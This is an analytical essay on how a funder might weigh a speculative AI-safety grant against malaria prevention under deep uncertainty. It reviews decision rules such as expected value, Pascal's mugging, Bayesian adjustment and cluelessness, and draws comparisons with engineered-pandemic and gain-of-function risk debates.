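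Many people reject the moral premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Economists also usually discount future benefits. At 3% a year, saving a life in 100 years is worth about a twentieth of saving one today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses no discount rate in its main estimate of the value of halving all human-made catastrophic risk, because the usual rates would make the distant future almost worthless. Its estimated benefits are smaller at higher rates.

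Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument is too demanding for democratic governments. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, so a government could justify extreme sacrifices that most voters would refuse to make. They want longtermists to support policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and believe these would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could then try to persuade people to pay a little more for things that mainly benefit future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

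### If the danger persists

Thorstad, whose objections to the power-seeking argument appear above, has shown that saving humanity once is worth much less if it remains in danger. In his simplest model, each century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

With a risk of 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries. With a risk of 20%, it is worth only four.

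Now suppose a grant removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v ÷ r, which includes this century and the chance of later ones. The gain is therefore:

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether that risk is 1% or 50%. A higher risk means the grant prevents more danger now, but also that humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit much. People who believe the danger is great and permanent cannot use that belief to argue that reducing it once has astronomical value.

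The result changes if the danger soon passes. Longtermists often assume that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by a long and much safer future. The next table applies this reasoning to the example grant, with AI as the only threat, a 3% risk this century and 10 billion lives in each century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives gained | Cost per life |
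|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150,000 | $67 |
| 3% | 1 million | $10 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | $0.33 |
| 0.01% | 300 million | $0.03 |

The grant still looks far better than malaria nets when the risk stays at 3%, because the calculation counts people in later centuries. But after the hundredfold cut in relative risk reduction, the grant's cost rises to $1,000 per life, and the comparison again depends on how well the grant works.

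Cotra has said that the prospect of a much safer future is an important part of the case for longtermism. A civilisation spread over many planets would be hard to destroy, and well-aligned AI might help to protect it. But new technologies have given people more ways to destroy themselves, and nobody has evidence about the risk in the year 3000. A funder who gives the last row a 1% chance still gets 3 million expected lives from it, more than from the row where the risk stays at 3%. Whether such an unlikely possibility should dominate a decision depends on the decision rule.

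A grant could also have lasting effects, for instance by helping to create an institution that keeps AI safe for centuries. If the risk were a constant 3% per century, a grant that lowered it by the same fraction in every century would be worth about 33 times as much as one that lowered it only in this century. The applicant would then have to explain why the institution would last.

### How much consumption to give up

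*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers how much a whole society should spend to prevent extinction from AI, and compares the problem with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people tried to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year, which is an upper limit because it is the value of removing the whole risk.

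Jones then adds assumptions about how well the spending works. In his main case, a 1% risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best level averages 8.1%, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is very low or too hard to reduce.

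Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values an average person's remaining life after ten years at about 120 years' consumption, so this reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the benefit with one year's spending instead of ten. If it counted all ten, the best level of spending in the main case would be zero.

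Even then, small grants could still be worthwhile. A year's US GDP is nearly $30 trillion, and at the rate Jones assumes, the first $10 million removes about one eight-millionth of the risk. Even the pessimistic version of the example grant removes eight times as much. The first few billion dollars could easily reduce risk more per dollar than the average over trillions, but Jones has no measurements of how much more.

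*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, estimates the value of complete safety. They imagine a planner who acts for everyone in a world where AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption a year.

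These results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the planner would accept only a 0.28% chance. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But they estimate what safety is worth, not what research can achieve, so their figures support that conclusion only if more spending would reduce the risk.

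Society also cannot decide how much to sacrifice by considering each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two future disasters, each of which would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent one of them, but only 60% to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, they are best off preventing only one, even though either project would be worthwhile by itself. A government considering spending a large share of national income on AI safety should therefore assess it together with its plans for pandemics and nuclear war. A $10 million grant is too small for this to matter, so a funder can assess it separately.

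## Choosing a decision rule when the numbers are unreliable

The example $10 million AI grant would save between about 30 and 24,000 lives in expectation, depending on which estimates a funder believes. Spending the same amount on malaria would save 2,000. Better estimates may not arrive before the funder has to decide, so the choice depends partly on its decision rule, the method it uses to choose a grant when the numbers are uncertain.

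### Maximising expected value

The most common rule is to average over the uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to four cases, in which the risk is 3% or 0.38% and the AI grant removes 0.01% of it or a hundredth as much. The grant saves about 6,800 lives on average, so under this rule the funder should choose it over the malaria grant. Yet the malaria grant does more good in two of the four cases, and the case with the higher risk and the larger reduction accounts for 88% of the average.

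The best argument for the rule is that it does well over many decisions. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving considers a $1 million grant that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, and otherwise achieves nothing, as promising as one that is certain to prevent 500. A funder that made 100 separate risky grants could expect about ten to succeed, which would prevent as many deaths as 100 safe grants.

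Hits-based giving extends this reasoning to a whole budget. The funder backs many projects that will probably fail, as venture capitalists do, and relies on a few large successes to make up for the failures. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. These cases show that a speculative grant can have very large benefits, but they don't show how often this happens, because people remember successes more than failures, a problem Open Philanthropy acknowledged.

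Coefficient Giving's record is mixed. It was an early funder of David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, which helped him win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also funded research on gene drives against malaria, which has not yet saved lives. It funded a campaign for pandemic preparedness too, but the government never authorised most of the proposed funding.

The argument from many decisions is weaker for AI risk. Vaccine projects succeed or fail separately, and the funder finds out which ones worked. AI safety grants all concern the same possible catastrophe, so a funder can make a thousand of them without affecting whether it happens, and may never learn which ones worked.

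Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It therefore sees high uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, even when a riskier one looks better. One likely cause of the optimism is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. Suppose 20 proposals would each save 1,000 lives, and the estimates for them are unbiased but typically off by 500. The highest estimate will, on average, be more than 1,900. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that the curse can affect informal judgements too. Estimates for AI grants are much noisier than those for malaria grants, so AI grants will tend to rank highest on a mixed list even if they are no better on average.

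### Tiny probabilities of vast value

A funder that maximises expected value has to take any payoff seriously if it is large enough. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if he is not paid. However unlikely the threat, he can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the 1,000 die and save no one else. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles fanaticism.

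*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that any rule that avoids fanaticism has its own problems. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for an immense number of years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

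Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing such gambles must do at least one of three things:

- It is reckless, and would give up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough gain.
- It is timid, and sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity may seem the least bad of these. One way to justify it is to put an upper limit on how valuable a future can be, so that extra years eventually add almost nothing. But then the value of saving people on Earth could depend on how many happy beings live in distant galaxies, because their happiness might already bring the total value close to the limit. Recklessness instead leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

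The case for the example AI grant does not depend on settling this dispute. At a 3% risk, the grant saves lives at about $420 each even if only the 8 billion people alive today count. The dispute matters much more for the longtermist case. On the earlier figures, even a 1% chance that later centuries will be very safe is worth 3 million expected lives. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation.

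Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that making this move repeatedly undermines the longtermist case. Suppose the funder also thinks there is only a 1% chance that the grant works as described and a 1% chance that future lives count fully. The safe-future scenario then contributes 300 lives, fewer than the malaria grant saves. Thorstad is right that such doubts compound quickly, although 1% may be too low for either claim.

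### Whether one grant's chance is too small to count

Some thinkers propose ignoring chances below a threshold. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day, a risk most people ignore. The example grant's chance of preventing extinction is 3 in a million if the extinction risk is 3%, and 0.38 in a million if it is 0.38%. The table compares these chances with four proposed thresholds.

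| Proposed by | Ignore chances below | Grant at 3% risk | Grant at 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Borel | 1 in 1 million | Count | Ignore |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count |

A donor who funds an AI grant is paying for the grant's effect on the risk, and that effect is tiny. Defenders of these grants often answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the risk itself is not tiny, which is true even on the superforecasters' estimate but doesn't address the size of the grant's effect.

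Kosonen (2023) gives a better answer in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. According to a summary of the paper, she imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each with very little chance of stopping it. Launching them all would almost certainly work, but someone who judged each defence separately would launch none, which seems absurd.

AI grants may be similar. In the earlier illustration, the whole field spends $10 billion over ten years and removes 10% of the risk. If the risk is 3%, that spending has a 3 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is above every threshold in the table. But if the $10 billion were split equally among 1,000 funders, and each applied Buffon's threshold to its own $10 million grant, none of them would give.

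A commenter on the summary objects that a donor controls only its own grant, so someone who cares only about consequences should compare the results of giving and not giving. What others do matters only if the donor can influence it. This is a serious objection for a small donor who wants to ignore tiny chances. It matters less for Coefficient Giving, which expects to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in a year. At the example grant's rate, that much money would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction.

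Greaves and MacAskill use a more cautious estimate, that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. They admit that the case is less clear for individual donors. On their estimate, a $10 million grant has only a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

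### Discounting noisy estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky proposed a different way to treat extravagant claims. He accepted the goal of maximising expected value but argued that a rough calculation is only a noisy measurement of it, so a funder should combine the calculation with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected of the grant before seeing the calculation.

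Karnofsky gave the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66. With that adjustment, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because the evidence for it is much better.

Grants do not come with a number of reviews, so the calculation uses spreads (standard deviations) instead. It assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky:

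adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior spread² + estimate ÷ error spread²) ÷ (1 ÷ prior spread² + 1 ÷ error spread²)

The prior and the estimate each get less weight the wider their spread. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the adjusted value is simply the estimate divided by (1 + error spread²):

- An estimate of 2 with an error spread of 1 becomes 2 ÷ 2 = 1.
- An estimate of 1,000 with an error spread of 1,000 becomes 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001.

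The larger claim ends up worth a thousandth of the smaller one. A mugger who threatens more people therefore weakens his own case, provided the likely error grows in proportion to the threat. Assuming a fixed 99.99% chance that his claim is false does not have this effect, because he can offset it by threatening 10,000 times as many people.

Karnofsky's argument depends largely on the prior being a normal distribution. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that a normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean. An estimate of 1,000 is a thousand standard deviations above the mean, so the prior practically rules it out before anyone looks at the evidence.

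A heavy-tailed prior makes extreme values rare but possible. One example is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Under this prior, grants can easily differ by factors of ten or 100. The table applies different priors to the example grant's most optimistic estimate, 24,000 lives, assuming that the typical AI grant of this size saves 240. In the log-normal rows, the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. In the normal row, its error has a spread of 24,000 lives.

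| Prior | Middle 95% of grants | Expected lives saved | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −240 to 720 lives | about 240 | Malaria |
| Narrow log-normal | 24 to 2,400 lives | about 1,000 | Malaria |
| Wide log-normal | 2.4 to 24,000 lives | about 9,000 | AI |

The decision therefore depends on how much AI grants differ in value, which nobody has measured. Health charities pose the same problem. David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell essay, considered a programme that supposedly saved a life for $100 and assumed this figure came from the best 5% of such charities. The typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities vary tenfold in cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they vary 10,000-fold.

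A log-normal prior can also overrate grants, because it has no negative values and so rules out the possibility that a grant does harm. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less certain of the reasoning behind an action.

A funder also has to avoid discounting the same estimate twice. If the applicant has already lowered the figure because it looked too good to be true, applying the full adjustment again will make the grant look worse than it is.

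Karnofsky did not want funders to rely on the formula, because he thought an explicit prior would leave out too much of what they knew. He preferred conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of argument, and wanted funders to demand more evidence when someone asked for more money. This is good advice even for a funder that rejects his prior. It also gives applicants a reason to show how they reached their figures, whereas taking every estimate at face value rewards whoever gives the highest number.

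### Maximin, regret and precaution

Other rules don't use probabilities. A funder that follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin favours malaria over AI safety, even though extinction is about the worst outcome there is, because a $10 million grant cannot rule out extinction. The worst case therefore includes extinction whichever grant the funder chooses, but with the malaria grant 2,000 people would have lived longer first. Maximin also favours malaria if the funder compares expected lives saved, because the AI grant saves only 30 in its worst case.

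Minimax regret leads to the opposite choice. Regret here is the number of additional lives the funder could have saved by choosing the other grant. If the most optimistic AI estimate is right, a funder that chooses the malaria grant has a regret of 22,000 lives. A funder that chooses the AI grant has a regret of at most 1,970, so the AI grant has the smaller maximum regret.

Both rules are very sensitive to which cases the funder considers, so whoever lists the cases can largely decide the result. If the funder adds a case in which the AI grant speeds up dangerous development and causes 25,000 deaths in expectation, the maximum regret of choosing AI rises to 27,000 and malaria becomes the better choice.

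Precaution is the looser idea that people should guard against grave harm without waiting for proof. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) applies a version of it to research. A developer loses some time by rejecting a safety method that would have worked, but could cause a catastrophe by trusting one that fails. Worley concludes that researchers should prefer the first mistake.

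Worley's reasoning makes sense for someone deciding whether to switch on a powerful system, but less for someone deciding what research to fund. A failed project is dangerous only if people rely on its results. And if companies are going to build the system anyway, refusing to fund a method that would have worked could be disastrous. A funder can still apply the reasoning by paying a second team to look for flaws in a grantee's method before any developer depends on it.

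### Choosing what works acceptably in many cases

Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty. Analysts list many plausible futures, test each option in all of them, and look for one that does acceptably in most. They then identify the conditions under which it fails and try to improve it. Pilditch likewise recommends changing the measure of success to suit the problem, which here means no longer looking for a single best answer.

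The method often leads to decisions that the funder can revise. Suppose a funder first spends $1 million of the AI grant on a trial of a safety method. If the trial shows that the method works and that developers will adopt it, the other $9 million goes to the AI project. Otherwise, it goes to malaria. The next table shows the expected lives saved, assuming that the trial is always accurate and contributes a tenth of the full project's benefit.

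| Case | Malaria grant | AI grant | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% risk, grant works as estimated | 2,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.38% risk, grant works as estimated | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3% risk, a hundredth of the effect | 2,000 | 240 | about 1,800 |
| 0.38% risk, a hundredth of the effect | 2,000 | 30 | about 1,800 |

Starting with a trial gives up about 200 lives in the bad cases and keeps all the benefit in the good ones. The funder does not need to know whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%, because at either figure the AI grant is better than the malaria grant if it works.

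No real trial would be this reliable. A funder can find out within a year or two whether developers adopt a method, but not whether the method would control a system far more capable than current ones. A trial also takes time, and delay is harmful if powerful AI is close. The funder still has to decide what result is acceptable. A funder that insists on saving at least 2,000 lives in every case has to choose malaria.

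### Imprecise probabilities

A funder can also work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the usual version, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the funder is sure that the AI grant removes 0.01% of the risk, and unsure only whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%, the AI grant is better. If the AI grant might have only a hundredth of that effect, neither grant is better, and the rule lets the funder choose either.

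Greaves and MacAskill doubt that imprecision can defeat the longtermist case. They get a figure as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety by assuming only 100 trillion future people, a 0.001% risk from AI, and $1 billion of spending that removes just 0.001% of that risk. They think this figure would be unreasonable as a single estimate and, with less confidence, that no reasonable range would include it. Their confidence depends on counting future people. If a funder counts only people alive now, reasonable estimates for AI safety range from below the malaria grant's figure to above it.

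Some people dislike unknown odds, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. A funder with this attitude might choose malaria prevention over work on AI risk because the benefits of preventing malaria are better measured.

Greaves and MacAskill consider ambiguity aversion irrational, although some philosophers defend it. They add that an ambiguity-averse altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not in how much credit they can take for it. Suppose someone already wins $100 if a red ball comes out of the unknown urn. Adding a $100 bet on black from that urn guarantees $100, even though each bet alone is uncertain. Similarly, an AI grant with an uncertain effect could make the future less uncertain, and nobody has shown that it would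 make the future more uncertain.

### When the direction of the effect is unknown

Cluelessness is the worry that funders cannot tell whether the long-run effects of a grant are good or bad. Even a trip to the shops can change who meets whom and therefore who is born, with unpredictable consequences for centuries. In 2016 Greaves argued that such effects cancel out in expectation, because people have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. Cases are harder when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, as in AI safety, where a method that makes systems safer can also make them more useful and speed up their development.

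History offers some support for the worry. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the distant future. Those people would probably have overlooked the value of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. Modern funders could be making mistakes just as large. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can allow for possibilities they have not thought of, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is no more likely to help than to harm.

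How much more likely a grant must be to help than to harm depends on the other estimates. Suppose the example grant either lowers the risk by the estimated amount or raises it by the same amount. If the risk is 3%, the grant needs more than a 54% chance of lowering it to do more good than malaria prevention. If the risk is 0.38%, it needs more than an 83% chance. Reasonable people could think a well-chosen project meets the 54% threshold, but the 83% threshold requires much more confidence than the field's history justifies for most grants.

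Cluelessness also applies to malaria grants, because saving children's lives affects population, economic growth and politics for generations, so it is not a reason to prefer those grants by default. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that people who use imprecise probabilities and care about the whole future may be unable to rank even ordinary charities. A funder can avoid this problem by leaving out long-run effects, but it then has to leave them out for both the malaria grant and the AI grant.

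Funders can respond by paying for research on the effects of interventions or by saving their money until those effects are clearer. Greaves and MacAskill point out that either option could be better than any direct attempt to improve the future now. Saving works only if there is still time to use the money once the effects are clearer.

### The low bar for taking a risk seriously

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a more modest argument that avoids many of these difficulties. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

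Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price wants a technology that could kill everyone to meet a much stricter standard than NASA's. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI is 38,000 times as high. By this standard, a plausible case is enough to justify investigating the risk, and dismissing it requires extreme confidence. Price thinks the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply, because leading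 AI scientists are among those worried and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

The argument works well for investigation because investigation is cheap. Suppose a funder is about to choose the malaria grant, and a $100,000 review has a 1 in 20 chance of showing that the AI grant would save 24,000 lives. The review is then worth 1,100 lives in expectation, while spending the same money on malaria would save 20.

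A plausible case needs more than a frightening story. Thorstad points out that anyone can invent catastrophes, such as a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Reviewing 1,000 such stories at $100,000 each would cost a funder $100 million. Yetter-Chappell replies that the carol story is not remotely as credible as the claims longtermists rely on. AI risk is also far more credible than the carol story, because it has a proposed mechanism, relevant experiments and support from some leading scientists. These are reasons to investigate AI risk in particular, which the size of the feared harm alone would not provide.

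Price gives no rule for how much to spend, and none follows from his argument. A risk of 0.38% is far too high to ignore, but that does not make every grant intended to reduce it a good one. NASA could have acted on the engineers' warning by delaying the launch, and it had good reason to think a delay would help. A funder that cites Price to support the $10 million grant still has to show what the grant would change and why the money would not do more good elsewhere.

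## Comparing the case with engineered pandemics

A funder worried about rare catastrophes could instead spend the money on preventing an engineered pandemic, one caused by a pathogen that people have built or altered. This risk is also speculative, because no engineered pandemic has killed people on the scale feared. Many people still consider it better grounded than the risk from AI, because pandemics have happened, unlike AI catastrophes.

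### What the biological record covers

The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many during the twentieth century (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*). Scientists also know how pathogens cause harm, and can measure how easily they spread and what share of infected people die. Nobody can measure an AI system's ability to take over the world in a comparable way.

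Laboratory accidents provide another kind of evidence. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, US laboratories reported 11 infections with dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010, none of which was fatal or spread to another person. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures from 1975 to 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

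Records of laboratory infections help a funder estimate how often staff become infected, but not how often an infection would start a catastrophe. The 1977 influenza epidemic may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. Neither is a confirmed case of an engineered pandemic.

Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people than natural disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, with five deaths. One reason is that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (Transformer, 2026). States have done more harm. A Japanese attack in China during the Second World War started an outbreak that killed an estimated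 30,000 people. A pandemic that killed 5 billion would be more than 150,000 times as deadly as that outbreak.

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that Toby Ord puts the existential risk over the next 100 years at 0.01% for natural pandemics and 3% for engineered ones. Almost all the pandemic risk he sees therefore comes from engineered pandemics, which have never happened, so natural plagues give a funder little evidence about the gap between the two estimates.

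The argument for that higher figure is conceptual. In nature, a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly may have less chance to spread. But untreated rabies is nearly always fatal, the 1918 influenza reached almost every community on Earth, and someone might be able to combine such traits in one pathogen. Biologists have not observed that combination, but they have observed each trait separately, which gives this argument better support than the argument that AI systems will seek power.

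### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have stopped work before because of a hypothetical catastrophe. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment.

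In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for those they suspected were more dangerous, and to keep postponing a few. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976.

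One team then tested this fear by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other studies found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. The institutes began to relax their rules in 1979 and soon required few special precautions for most experiments. Scientists have since done a great deal of genetic engineering without causing the epidemic that Berg's colleagues feared.

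The pause lasted only about seven months, but the containment rules slowed work on animal and human genes for several years because many laboratories lacked the required facilities. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also halted some work at its universities for several months. It is hard to say how much this delayed useful medicines.

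Sceptics of AI risk can fairly cite this as a case in which leading experts feared something that turned out to be mostly harmless. Supporters can reply that the burden of the precautions was small compared with the possible harm, and that the experts changed their minds as evidence came in. Both lessons depend on conditions that AI does not fully share. Biologists could test the danger on mice, but AI researchers cannot test a system that nobody has built. The biologists were also a small community that relied heavily on public money, which made it easier for them to agree to stop than it is for competing AI companies. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the outcome is not evidence that deliberate misuse is unlikely.

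### The dispute over making flu viruses more transmissible

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. Around 2011, when that share was about 60%, two laboratories altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. They wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such research in early 2012, and that it lasted more than eight months.

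In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), two public health researchers, supported the decision in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They estimated the danger in three steps:

1. Infection: US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, reported four staff infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year.
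2. Escape: an infected worker would start a pandemic in 5% to 60% of cases. This makes the chance of a pandemic 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
3. Deaths: the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

They concluded that each laboratory-year of this work would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. (Their article gives the smallest pandemic toll as 2 million, but its inputs multiply to about 17 million, which is the toll needed to produce the figure of 2,000.) Even on the lowest estimate, the expected deaths from one laboratory-year would equal the number of lives saved by the hypothetical $10 million malaria grant.

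Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret studies, used the same accident reports. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated that a worker in his Rotterdam laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Even if such an event killed 1.4 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.04 per laboratory-year.

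Fouchier's estimate of the chance of a pandemic is about 40 million times lower. The table breaks down the difference and includes the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's (2015) *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and the risk should be counted per worker | 14 | No cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a rate of 0.15% a year |
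| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Accident rates already reflect vaccination against many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The altered virus may resist them |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone must first notice the infection |
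| The virus is adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 | The purpose of the experiments was to learn about spread in people |

Fouchier's factor of 100,000 is the product of three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100. He acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each safety precaution worked, but he considered his figures conservative.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose drugs and quarantine together reduce the risk 500-fold when someone notices an exposure, but staff miss one infection in ten. Neither measure helps in the missed cases, so together they reduce the overall risk only about tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe, so even the best equipment in the original laboratory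 could not protect people elsewhere.

An estimate as low as Fouchier's is also very sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right instead, the risk of a pandemic is at least one in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby may have overestimated the risk too. They accepted that many of the laboratories were safer than the ones in their data, and that a virus able to spread between ferrets might not spread between people. Fouchier noted that a decade of such studies had caused no recorded infections. That record is some evidence against the highest levels of risk, but it does little to rule out Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. At that rate, the 14 laboratories doing this kind of work on bird flu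 in 2017 would together have only a 1.4% to 14% chance of starting a pandemic in ten years.

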